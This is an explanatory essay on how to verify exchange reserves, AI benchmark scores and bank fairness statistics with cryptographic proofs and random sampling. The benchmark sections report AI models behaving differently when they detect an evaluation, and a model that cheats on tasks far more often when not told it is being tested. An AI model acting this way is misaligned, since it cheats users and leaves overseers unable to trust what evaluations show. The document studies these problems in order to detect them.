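ForkLog's *Expert Identifies Vulnerability in Binance's Reserve Audit Mechanism* reports that Enrico Bottazzi, a researcher at Privacy Scaling Explorations, later described an attack that works even if the program is correct. Suppose an exchange owes its customers 1,000 bitcoin and has 900. It invents a customer who has borrowed 100 bitcoin against obscure tokens whose quoted value is higher than the loan. The invented customer's net balance is positive, so the proof still verifies, and the stated bitcoin liabilities fall to 900. The exchange must also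 show that it holds the obscure tokens, but these could be cheap to buy if their quoted price is as unrealistic as the one that misled Nostra. Bottazzi suggested adding each customer's collateral to the protocol.

### Debts and borrowed coins

Even with an accurate list of customers, the inequality leaves out other debts that can bankrupt a company, such as bank loans, unpaid taxes and salaries. An exchange that holds 1,000 bitcoin but owes 1,000 to its customers and 300 to a lender would pass, though it can't pay everyone.

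Control of a coin also doesn't show who owns it. An exchange could borrow 200 bitcoin in the morning, run the proof at noon and return them in the evening. The coins might not even have to move, since a friendly owner could help the exchange produce the signatures. Dagher and colleagues point out that moving all the coins to one address would not prove ownership either, because several parties can secretly share control of an address. Their protocol has an optional extension to detect exchanges that lend each other coins. Each exchange publishes a tag computed from each private key it uses, so a key used in two exchanges' proofs produces the same tag in both. This works only if all the exchanges run the proof for the same moment, and it cannot detect coins borrowed from a lender that isn't an exchange.

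Decisions about scope can also change the result. In December 2022, the accounting firm Mazars found Binance's bitcoin liabilities about 97% covered when it left out certain assets that customers had pledged for loans, and more than fully covered when it included them, according to Crypto Valley Journal. Mazars soon stopped doing such work for crypto companies, citing concerns about how the public understood the reports, Fortune (2023) reported. In January 2026, Binance began to include its own balances in the reported totals and said that leaving them out had inflated its reserve ratio, according to TradeInformer's *Binance updates Proof of Reserves policy in “commitment to transparency”*. On February 1, its ratio for bitcoin was 100.07%, according to MEXC's *Binance Proof of Reserves* (2026), so counting even a small omitted debt could bring it below 100%.

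A proof of reserves also goes out of date. In December 2026, Crypto.com's public report still showed balances from December 2022 (Smith, 2026, *Crypto.com's Proof-of-Reserves Gap Fuels Transparency Questions*).

### What regulators have said

In *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023), investor-advocate staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, warned that these reports "do not provide any meaningful assurance". The work behind them probably doesn't cover liabilities or reveal whether the company borrowed the assets, and it doesn't show what happens to the assets the next day. In one common type of engagement, the exchange's own management decides which procedures the outside firm performs. The advisory is a staff opinion, not a rule. It concerns accountants' reports more than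 cryptographic proofs, which do cover customer balances, but its points about borrowed assets and later changes in holdings apply to both. The SEC has also told investors not to treat such reports as a substitute for an audit.

Recent rules mostly build on these reports instead of replacing them. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, requires monthly independent examinations of stablecoins, which are tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of money. Bloomberg Government's *Crypto’s Rules Are Here. 2026 Will Be About Making Them Work* describes these examinations as narrower than audits. Criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants call for reconciling the outstanding tokens with the assets available to redeem them. A stablecoin issuer's input problem is roughly the reverse of an exchange's, because anyone can count the tokens on a public blockchain, but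 the assets behind them are largely in banks and government securities.

In October 2026 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission moved to open an optional federal route for crypto exchanges that would require proof of reserves, according to International Business Times' *CFTC Moves To Bring More Crypto Trading Under Federal Oversight* (2026). From January 1, 2027, Brazil's central bank will require licensed exchanges to show every day that they have sufficient assets, according to MEXC's *Brazil central bank orders daily crypto exchange asset proof by 2027* (2026). Daily reports would make it more expensive for an exchange to pass the check with borrowed coins, since it would have to keep borrowing them, but they would not reveal whether the exchange had omitted a customer.

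### The chance of catching an omission

An exchange that leaves Ann out of the tree can still produce a valid proof for everyone else. Only Ann can discover this, and only if she checks. Suppose the exchange omits m customers and each of them checks independently with probability p. One customer fails to check with probability 1 − p, and all m fail to check with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance that at least one of them notices is therefore

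1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

With p = 1% and m = 500, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Omitting 69 customers carries a 50% risk of detection. For a given p, the risk doesn't depend on how many customers the exchange has, so 500 omissions are as risky among ten million accounts as among ten thousand. It also doesn't depend on the size of the balances, so an exchange would prefer to omit its largest accounts, but their owners probably check more often.

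The formula assumes that the exchange doesn't know who will check. If the exchange omits m customers, and the i-th of them checks with probability pᵢ, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ). The exchange chooses which customers to omit. Suppose 5% of customers each check with probability 20% and the other 95% never check. The average is still 1%, but an exchange that omits 500 customers from the second group has no chance of being caught.

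Exchanges can make good guesses about which customers will check their proofs, because customers usually have to visit the exchange's website to get them. An account is fairly safe to omit if its owner has never opened the verification page or hasn't logged in for three years. Jump Crypto also describes an exchange that takes a day to answer each request. In that time, it could put the customer who asked back into the tree, remove someone else and publish a new root.

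One complaint may not be enough to expose the exchange, either. Customers misremember their balances on the snapshot date, and some make false accusations. Dagher and colleagues concede that an omitted customer has no cryptographic evidence, because customers give their orders with a password and not with a digital signature. Outsiders can't tell who is right from the proof alone. Using the same 5% and 95% groups, Jump Crypto calculated how many accounts an exchange could omit and still have a 90% chance of escaping:

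| Share of checkers the exchange can avoid | If 1 complaint exposes it | If it takes 10 | If it takes 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 624 | 4,122 |
| 50% | 21 | 1,246 | 8,240 |
| 90% | 105 | 6,223 | 41,183 |
| 99% | 1,054 | 62,214 | 411,795 |

The bottom right corner is an extreme case, and Jump Crypto doesn't claim that it is realistic. But even the 1,054 accounts in the bottom left are about a hundred times as many as the simple formula allows.

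Among the remedies that Jump Crypto considers, undercover auditors seem the most promising. They would open accounts that look like anyone else's, let some go dormant and check that the exchange has included them all. If auditors own 50 dormant accounts and the exchange omits a tenth of all dormant accounts, there is about a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) that at least one of theirs is missing. If it omits one in a thousand, the chance is only about 5%, so this method is much better at finding large frauds than small ones. Auditors would also have better records than most customers, and people would be more likely to believe them.

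### The two directions of audit testing

Accountants had a rule for this long before cryptocurrencies. To test whether recorded sales are genuine, an auditor picks entries from the sales ledger and looks for the shipping documents behind them. This is called vouching. To test whether the ledger is complete, the auditor uses tracing, which starts with shipping documents and looks for the matching entries. In general, a test of completeness has to start from evidence outside the dataset.

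An auditor who draws 10,000 entries from an exchange's tree and phones every customer listed may find that all of them are real. This check would expose invented customers, but it couldn't find omitted ones however many entries the auditor drew, because omitted customers have no entries. Ann's check works because she already knows what she deposited and looks for it in the tree.

Which test matters more depends on how the prover could benefit from cheating. An exchange wants to overstate its assets and understate its debts, so the assets mainly need vouching and the debts mainly need tracing. A developer who wants a high benchmark score can gain by inventing easy questions or dropping hard ones, so a test set needs both vouching and tracing.

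### Who could play the customer's part in AI

The people and institutions whose data should be in a training set are the natural ones to check it. If a vendor says that its model learned from every patient in a drug trial, a patient who reacted badly could look for their own record. This check doesn't work when a developer denies having used a novel, because the novel will be missing from the committed data whether or not the denial is true.

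For a test set, the people who wrote the questions could do the checking. The developer in the earlier example left out 500 of 1,000 questions to prove a score of 90%. If 500 different people wrote the missing questions and each has a 1% chance of checking, there is a 99.3% chance that someone will notice. The developer also has less freedom than an exchange, because it needs to drop questions that its model got wrong, and the people who wrote those may be the ones who check. A signed receipt from the test's publisher would settle the kind of dispute that an exchange's customer can't win. But m is the number of independent checkers, not the number of questions, so if a single contractor wrote all 500, the chance falls to 1%.

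Users could check a log of prompts for their own conversations in the same way. An exchange can leave out customers who have forgotten their accounts, but a company that removes conversations that drew complaints is removing those of the users who are probably most willing to check. If the developer's own employees wrote a private test, nobody outside the company would know that a question was missing, so p is zero.

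## Proving a benchmark score without revealing the model

A developer who writes its own test controls both the questions and the model. South and colleagues designed their system mainly for an easier case, in which the model's weights are secret but the benchmark is public, so anyone can judge the questions. The proofs then show that the developer has a model that earns the stated score, and they let customers check later that they are getting that model.

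The second job matters because a developer could switch models after the test. South and colleagues imagine a vendor who behaves as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. The vendor gives up some performance to tune a model to be safe and unbiased, publishes the safety results, and then serves customers the untuned model.

### From the model to the score

The developer first compiles the model into a circuit, a list of equations that all hold only if every step of the computation is correct. Suppose an artificial neuron multiplies two inputs by the weights 3 and 2, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero. With inputs 4 and −7, it computes 12 − 14 = −2 and outputs 0. The circuit has equations for the multiplications and the addition, and a lookup table for replacing negative results with zero. Compiling also produces a large proving key for the developer and a small verification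 key for everyone else.

Next, the developer runs the model on the benchmark as usual and records its answers. For each question x with answer y, it then proves that

there exist weights W such that H(W) = k and f(W, x) = y,

where k is a hash of the weights that the developer publishes. These proofs are zkSNARKs, zero-knowledge proofs that are short and that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in this system each token needs its own proof. The developer can generate the whole answer first, though, and compute the proofs in parallel afterwards.

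The simplest way to publish the score is to bundle all the proofs and let readers count the correct answers. The bundle exposes the model's answers, which a competitor could use to train a copy, but it also lets an auditor look for things the developer didn't report. A facial recognition model might score well overall but do much better on white and male faces than on others, which a reader could discover only from the individual answers. Alternatively, the developer can produce one more proof showing that all the individual proofs are valid, that they share the same k and that the score is r. This hides the answers, but someone has to check the program that calculates the score.

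### Challenging the provider later

Suppose a customer sends the provider a prompt and doubts that the answer came from the benchmarked model. The customer can challenge the provider to prove that weights with the hash k give that answer to that prompt. The provider can compute this proof after answering, so it doesn't have to delay its answers to everyone else.

As South and colleagues note, passing a challenge shows that the provider has a model with hash k that can produce the answer, but not that this model produced it at the time. Suppose the provider secretly handles 10% of requests with a cheaper model that gives the same answer as the advertised one 80% of the time, which could easily happen if the answers are single letters. Only 2% of all answers would then fail a challenge. A customer who challenges 30 answers at random would have a 45% chance of catching the provider (1 − 0.98³⁰),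 and would need about 150 challenges for a 95% chance. Long answers make detection much easier, because two models rarely write the same paragraph.

South and colleagues suggest rewarding customers whose challenges succeed. If a challenge costs $5 and has a 10% chance of exposing a switch, a reward of $50 covers the cost on average. The customer would also need evidence that the provider gave the disputed answer, such as a signature on it. Otherwise the customer and provider could have the same kind of argument as an exchange and a customer who says the exchange left them out.

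### What the proofs cost

In 2024 such proofs were practical only for small models. South and colleagues' software took 0.3 seconds per proof for a simple network that recognises handwritten digits. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, it took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte proving key. A verifier could check the proof in under three seconds. At that proving speed, proving a score on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would have taken 32 days if the developer computed the proofs one after another.

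Proving has since become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, roughly the same time as before for a model 28,000 times as large. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents, so 1,000 test questions of that length would take about 26 hours and cost $64.

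Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg describes for comparison, hides the weights. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters, at 111 tokens per second. By default it proves only the one token that follows a 1,024-token passage, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. Proving answers for 1,000 such passages would take about two and a half hours.

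Both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because floating-point arithmetic gives slightly different results depending on how the computer groups the operations. For Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version's first choice of next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time. Scores may differ less than this suggests, since on two newer Qwen models the two versions scored within 1.6 points of each other on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Still, a company that proves the score of one version and sells the other is selling a slightly different model from the one in the proof.

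### Why a hash does not rescue a private benchmark

Faster proofs don't change what the score means. South and colleagues write that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". They point out that a developer could train a model specifically to do well on a benchmark and then serve that same model. The model would pass every check and could still be bad at everything else.

They call private benchmark results "information-free in a vacuum" and suggest a few ways to make them more useful. One is to publish a hash of the private dataset, so that the developer can at least show that its new model does better than its old one on the same test. The hash establishes that both models were tested on the same questions, but the developer may have chosen those questions to favour the new one.

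Suppose the old and new models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both get the same 550 right, each gets another 150 right that the other misses, and both miss the remaining 150. The developer builds its private benchmark from the 150 questions that only the new model got right and 350 that both got right. On these 500 questions, the old model scores 70% and the new one 100%. The developer can prove both scores under the same hash, although the models are equally good.

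Publishing the hash before the new model exists would prevent this trick, because the developer couldn't yet know which questions the new model would get right. But the developer would still have the file and could train the new model on it. South and colleagues also propose separate proofs of facts about the dataset. These could show, for example, that the file contains 500 different questions, 100 from each of five subjects, but not whether the developer discarded other questions.

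### The other inputs to a score

A benchmark score depends on the system prompt, tools, sampling settings and grader as well as the questions. The system prompt contains the standing instructions the model receives before each question. Sampling settings control how much chance affects the choice of each token, and the grader decides whether an answer counts as correct. Developers often publish scores with very little information about the prompts, tools or sampling they used, as Marie complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026), so two published scores may not be comparable even if both are correct.

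| Input | What a proof can bind | What an outsider has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The file that matches a published hash | Whether the questions suit the claim, and whether the model saw them in training |
| Answer key | The official answers | Whether they are right |
| System prompt | The exact text | Whether customers' requests come with the same text |
| Sampling settings | The degree of randomness, the random seed and the length limit | Whether the developer tried other settings first |
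| Tools | The text that the model received from a tool | Whether the tool really returned it, and whether it gave away the answer |
| Grader | The program or model that marked the answers | Whether it marks them well |
| Model version | The weights with hash k | How many other versions the developer tested |

Existing systems don't bind everything in the middle column. Solberg's binds the prompt, the weights, the random seed and the rule for when the answer ends. It derives the seed partly from a nonce that the client supplies, so the provider can't keep trying seeds until it gets an answer it likes. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check sampling and accepts a truncated reply as if it were complete.

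The grader for multiple-choice questions is simple, and the proof only has to cover a comparison of letters. In coding tests, the grader has to run the model's code. South and colleagues consider it much harder to prove the result of that run without revealing the code, because the proof must cover the execution as well as every token. If another AI model does the grading, the developer could prove that model's computation too, but the proof wouldn't show whether it scores long answers above good ones. If people do the grading, they can only sign their verdicts.

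Errors in the answer key can also make a high score suspicious. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores 95%. A model that scores 99% has matched most of the mistakes, and the most likely explanation is that the answer key was in its training data.

### The best of 20 honest scores

A developer can inflate a score without choosing a single question. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70%, and the developer tests it on 20 independent sets of 200 questions, all drawn fairly. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.24 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer can expect its best score to be about

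70% + 1.87 × 3.24% ≈ 76%.

The developer publishes this score with a valid proof. It could have proved any of the other 19 scores just as easily, including the worst, which would probably be around 64%. The proof doesn't depend on how many other tests the developer ran. A buyer who inspects the 200 published questions won't find anything wrong either, because each set is a fair sample.

Larger tests reduce the effect. With 2,000 questions in each set, the expected best of 20 scores is about 72%. The expected best score rises slowly as more sets are run, reaching about 78% with 100 sets of 200 questions. A reader who saw all 20 of the original scores could get a very good estimate by averaging them, since the average covers 4,000 questions and has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

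The developer can also do this with one set of questions instead of 20, by trying different system prompts, random seeds or versions of the model and keeping the best result. The gain from luck is usually smaller then, because scores on the same questions tend to rise and fall together. Some of the gain may also be real, since a prompt that helps on one test may help on others, but the proof can't separate real improvement from luck.

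### Selective testing in public

Some companies have selected their scores in this way on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a popular leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the lead-up to releasing its Llama 4 models.

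Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names to see how much luck alone could affect the results. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the 17-point difference is unremarkable, but a company that can withdraw the lower score gets the higher rank without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies is hard to dismiss as a competitor's complaint.

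Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, on the leaderboard and released a different version for download. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

South and colleagues' system would have helped with this second problem. Each proof comes with the hash of the weights, so readers could have seen that the hash changed from one benchmark to the next, or that it didn't match the model they had downloaded. They could not have learned from the proofs how many private versions Meta had tested.

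It is hard to say how common selective reporting is, but *GardenBench* (2026) calls it frequent and notes that outside researchers have measured lower scores on some benchmarks than the developers reported. A developer can also make an improvement look larger by testing the older model carelessly. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers on training models to reason better. The replicators did not find the improvements, because the papers had reported much lower starting scores than other people had measured for the same models. Proofs might not have prevented this, since a proof can verify that a low score was computed correctly even if the prompt was badly chosen.

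*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found no statistically significant sign that developers optimise for benchmarks or report scores strategically. It compared models' estimated abilities on nine benchmarks that leading developers had reported with their abilities on ten that the developers hadn't. With so few benchmarks, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect, but it is some evidence against the idea that scores on developers' favourite benchmarks are greatly inflated.

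### Test prompts and real use

Even if a developer reports every score, its customers may use the model for work that differs from the benchmark. Suppose a model gets 90% of short questions right and 50% of long ones. It scores 82% on a test with 80% short questions, but a law firm whose questions are 70% long would get only 62% accuracy. If the developer publishes separate scores for short and long questions, the firm can calculate this before it buys. It can't do so from a single proved score of 82%, which is a reason to prefer South and colleagues' bundle of individual proofs to the version that reveals only the total.

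Reweighting works only if the model answers a test question as it would answer the same question from a customer. Hsu and Arnesen note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) that models often detect that they are in an evaluation and occasionally change their behaviour in response. Their behaviour on test prompts may therefore differ from their behaviour with customers.

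The difference can go in either direction. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but explaining what the test was for moved the success rate substantially, in one direction when the explanation was right and in the other when it was wrong.

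Other models may behave differently simply because they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, described as very tentative, that added one line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark. With that line, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while the previous version's rate hardly changed. A proof can bind the prompts, including any such line, and a verifier who reads them can look for signs of a test. But the proof covers only what the model did with those prompts, and the verifier would have to run the model on more realistic ones to find out whether it behaves differently.

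### Public benchmarks, published runs and registration

A developer can rule out some of these tricks by naming a public benchmark and proving the model's score on all of it. Anyone can hash the public file and compare the result with the hash in the proof, so the developer can't drop questions or rewrite the answer key. The developer can still choose which of many benchmarks to report, and may have trained the model on the questions, on purpose or by accident.

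Public benchmarks can also become less useful over time. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, treats this as the most visible instance of wider problems with such tests, including leaked questions and wrong answer keys. Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include checks for leaks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions. This would help readers interpret a score, but an audit can miss a leak if the developer keeps its training data private. Secret questions are harder to leak, but someone other than the developer has to hold them.

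Publishing every run would remove the best-of-20 effect. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish the score of every version a company enters, including private ones, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. The Arena could enforce these rules because every entry passes through its system. But a developer who runs a benchmark on its own computers could publish five runs out of 20 and call the list complete. Nobody outside the company would have a reason to expect a sixth run, whereas a customer whom an exchange omits might complain.

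Registration means announcing the test, the settings and the number of runs before starting. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends a related practice for tests of dangerous knowledge in chemistry and biology. Developers would publish in advance examples of evidence that could signal a substantial increase in risk. This would make a worrying result harder to explain away.

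Registering a benchmark test shows when the developer announced it, but not whether the developer had already run it. A developer that already has the model and all 20 sets of questions can privately test the model on each set, register the one with the best score, and run it again as the official test. With the same settings and random seed, the model will give the same answers and score 76% again.

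To close the loophole, the developer has to commit to the model and settings before it knows the questions. Someone else could then draw 200 questions at random from a large pool, and the developer's expected score would be 70%, because it has only one attempt. If it doesn't like the result, it can commit to a slightly different model and try again, but a public register would show the first attempt.

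## Proving fair lending on a randomly drawn sample

A bank's lending model can be put to the same kind of test, with the bank committing first and someone else then drawing the cases at random. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for US banks to prove fairness statistics to examiners, the officials who inspect banks for the government. Banks now send examiners reports and sometimes the model and its data. This takes months and gives more people a chance to leak the material.

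The design is named after SR 11-7, guidance from 2011 on how banks should manage the risks of their models. Regulators replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026, a few months before the design appeared in August. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) superseded it, and *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, rescinded it the same day. The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to matter most for banks with over $30 billion in assets. The new guidance doesn't cover generative AI, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Uddin and colleagues match passages of the old guidance to statements that a bank could prove. Someone would have to redo that matching for the new guidance, but the proofs themselves don't depend on the matching.

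### The demographic-parity gap

The statistic in question is the demographic-parity gap, the difference between two groups' approval rates:

gap = | P(approved | white) − P(approved | nonwhite) |.

If a model denies 10% of white applicants and 20% of nonwhite applicants, the gap is 10 percentage points. This gap doesn't establish discrimination, because it doesn't account for the reasons for each denial, and one group may have lower incomes or larger debts on average.

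In US law, such gaps matter mainly for claims of disparate impact, where a practice harms a group regardless of intent. A rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ended liability for disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act on July 21, 2026. The bureau had already stopped using the concept in its inspections, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. Two organisations sued over the rule on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Federal examiners therefore have less reason to ask for this proof than they did a few years ago, but a bank could bias the sample behind any other statistic in the same way.

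### 32 proofs about 32,768 applications

Uddin and colleagues tested the design on public data, not inside a bank. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires most US mortgage lenders to report their applications each year. From the 2022 reports, the researchers kept 409,905 records of ordinary home-purchase loans that lenders had either made or denied. They trained a simple model to predict approval from the applicant's income, the loan amount, the applicant's debts relative to income, and the loan relative to the property's value. The model's gap was 6.53 points on the 102,477 records they held back from training.

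Their first sample had 64 records, only 12 of them from nonwhite applicants, and its gap was far from the true one. They switched to stratified sampling, which fixes how many records come from each group and draws them at random within the group. The final sample had 6,166 nonwhite and 26,602 white applicants. A circuit that added all the results at once overflowed, so they split the 32,768 records into 32 chunks of 1,024 and proved each chunk separately. Each proof shows how many applicants in each group the model approves, and anyone can add up the counts and calculate the gap.

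All 32 proofs passed. Each took just under 4 seconds to compute, and checking them all took less than 2 seconds. The proved gap was 6.24 percentage points, within 0.29 points of the gap across all the held-out records.

An earlier run had failed because of a single record whose loan-to-value ratio, probably a placeholder code, was about 2,900 standard deviations from the mean. The researchers then capped extreme values of all four inputs, and the gap on the held-out records fell from 9.11 to 6.53 points. They attribute the fall to that one record's effect on the fitted model. But the model never trained on that record, which was in the held-out data, so similar codes in the training data seem a likelier cause.

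Whatever the cause, the cleaning rule changed the gap by about nine times the sampling error. A bank that could try several cleaning rules and keep the most favorable one would have a lot of control over the result. Uddin and colleagues therefore want supervisors to approve the rule and publish it in advance.

### Who chooses the records

If the bank chooses the records, it can prove almost any gap in denial rates between groups. A bank that denies 20% of its nonwhite applicants can prove a rate of 10% by submitting nine approved nonwhite applicants for every denied one. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, found that a hand-picked audit sample can be hard to tell from a randomly drawn one.

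The design's first defence is a nonce from the examiner. A public function turns the nonce into a list of row numbers, and the bank has to prove its result for those rows. Since the bank can't predict the nonce, it can't put the favourable applicants in the rows the function will pick.

The bank can still remove unfavourable applicants from the whole pool before the nonce arrives. Uddin and colleagues noticed this problem in their own protocol and added a second step, in which the bank publishes a commitment to the pool before anyone issues the nonce. The proof must then show that the tested rows are the ones the nonce selects from the committed pool.

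But the bank could curate the pool before committing to it, so the pool needs to be checked against an outside record. An earlier design, in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), assumes that the bank's model runs on "approved input data". Uddin and colleagues propose tying the commitment to a report that the bank must file anyway, either the HMDA report or FR Y-14M, a monthly report on the loans that the largest banks hold. These reports are dated, and the bank can't quietly change them afterwards because the government has a copy. The HMDA report is the better choice here because FR Y-14M covers only existing loans, which leaves out everyone the bank turned down.

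The bank should also have to commit to its model before it sees the nonce. Otherwise it could train and submit a model that treats the 32,768 sampled applicants evenly. The paper's security argument requires an early commitment to the pool but does not require one for the model. Under the proposal, examiners would publish the nonce before the supervisory period starts, which could give the bank plenty of time to train such a model.

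### Where the nonce comes from

An examiner with access to a bank's data could also cheat to protect the bank, by trying thousands of nonces in private and announcing the one that gives the smallest gap. To prevent this, Uddin and colleagues would take the randomness from a public beacon, a service that publishes a fresh random value at regular intervals. They mention drand, which a group of organisations runs together, and a beacon from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The examiner would hash the beacon's value together with a label for the supervisory period, and the signature on that hash would be the nonce.

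A beacon alone doesn't solve the problem, because the supervisor could watch its values and issue the nonce when a convenient value appears. The remedy is to publish the schedule in advance, for example at the start of each quarter and for all banks at once. Only the value at the scheduled time then counts, and nobody knows that value when the schedule is set.

One more loophole seems to remain, because many common signature schemes let a signer produce many valid signatures on the same message. Since the nonce is the signature itself, a dishonest examiner could keep signing the same beacon value until one signature selected a sample they wanted. Using a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message would prevent this, as would deriving the row numbers from the beacon value alone and using the signature only to show who issued the nonce.

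### What the researchers built

Most of these safeguards exist only on paper, as Uddin and colleagues state clearly.

| Part of the protocol | In the experiment | In the full design |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | A fixed, published line of text | A signed beacon value, issued on a schedule set in advance |
| Drawing the rows | The researchers' code drew them before the proving began | The proof shows that the nonce selects those rows |
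| Pool | A file of HMDA records that the researchers held | A pool that the bank commits to when it files its report |
| Model | Weights built into the circuit | A separate commitment to the weights |

The experiment shows that proofs of this kind are fast enough for a model with about five parameters. It doesn't show that they work for gradient-boosted trees, which lenders use widely, because the proving software rejected the one the researchers tried. The proofs don't yet enforce any of the steps that would stop a bank from choosing its own data. Regulators would also have to set up the signing keys and public registry of nonces that the design assumes, since they currently have neither.

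### What random drawing buys

Suppose the full design worked, and the examiner drew 16,384 records at random from each of two groups. If the true denial rates are 10% and 20%, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 16,384 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 16,384) = √(0.25 / 16,384) ≈ 0.0039,

or 0.39 percentage points. The sample's gap would then fall between about 9.2 and 10.8 points 95% of the time. The sample in the experiment was less balanced. With 6,166 nonwhite and 26,602 white applicants and the same denial rates, the standard error would be about 0.54 points, and nearly 90% of the variance would come from the smaller group. Adding more white applicants to that sample would hardly help.

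Uddin and colleagues also worked out how an examiner should use such an estimate. If the policy limit is 5 points, the examiner flags a bank only when its estimate exceeds the limit by more than 1.645 standard errors, so a bank exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged. In their simulations of a bank with a true gap of 7 points, this rule flagged the bank 88.7% of the time with a sample of 32,768 records that had the experiment's mix of groups, but only 12.8% of the time with a sample of 1,024.

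The standard error also indicates how much a dishonest supervisor could gain by waiting for a convenient beacon value. A beacon that publishes every minute gives the supervisor 1,440 values a day to choose from. The lowest of 1,440 independent estimates is typically about 3.3 standard errors below the true value, so with 16,384 records in each group, a gap of 10 points could look like 8.7. That wouldn't hide a large violation, but it could easily bring a bank's 6-point gap below a 5-point limit.

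### A random sample from a curated pool

A randomly drawn sample resembles the pool it is drawn from, which may differ from the bank's full set of applicants. Suppose a bank denied 5,000 of 50,000 white applicants and 10,000 of 50,000 nonwhite applicants. Before committing to the pool, it deletes the records of 5,556 denied nonwhite applicants. The pool now has 44,444 nonwhite applicants, of whom the bank denied 4,444, or 10%, the same rate as for white applicants.

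The examiner then issues an unpredictable nonce, and the bank tests exactly the rows the nonce selects. With 16,384 records from each group, the standard error is about 0.33 points, so the bank will almost certainly prove a gap of less than 1 point. The true gap is 10 points, or about 30 standard errors. A larger sample would be slightly worse, because it would estimate the wrong number more precisely. The confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for the records the bank deleted before the sample was drawn.

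### Who prepares the filings

Tying the pool to the HMDA report would prevent this if the report included the 5,556 applicants. But the bank writes the report itself. Under the CFPB's *§ 1003.5 Disclosure and reporting*, a lender must submit its register of loans and applications by March 1 of the following year, and someone at the lender who knows the data must certify that they are accurate and complete. Lenders with at least 60,000 entries a year also report after each of the first three quarters. Other lenders would have to use the previous year's applicants for a fairness proof in the autumn.

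The filing is weaker evidence than a birthdate signed by a registry, because the bank itself supplies the data it is proving things about. It still makes cheating harder. The bank has to commit to one account of its lending before it knows which rows an examiner will test, and it can't give a different one to the people checking its fairness. The person who signs the certification also has a reason to ask questions about the data.

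If the government already has the register, though, the bank doesn't need to hide those records from its examiners. The examiners could draw the sample themselves, or calculate the gap in the bank's actual decisions from every entry. A zero-knowledge proof would still be useful for showing what a secret model does with the same applicants, for example when the bank wants approval for a model that has not yet made any decisions.

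### Who checks them

Bank examiners do test the registers. Under guidelines from the FFIEC (2017), the council through which US bank regulators coordinate their examinations, examiners compare a random sample of entries with the bank's own loan files. The sample is 79 entries for a register with 501 to 100,000 entries, and 159 for a larger one. For a sample of 79, examiners start with 35 files and may stop there if no data field has more than one error. Otherwise they check the remaining 44. If any field has four or more errors in total, the bank must correct that field throughout the register and resubmit the register.

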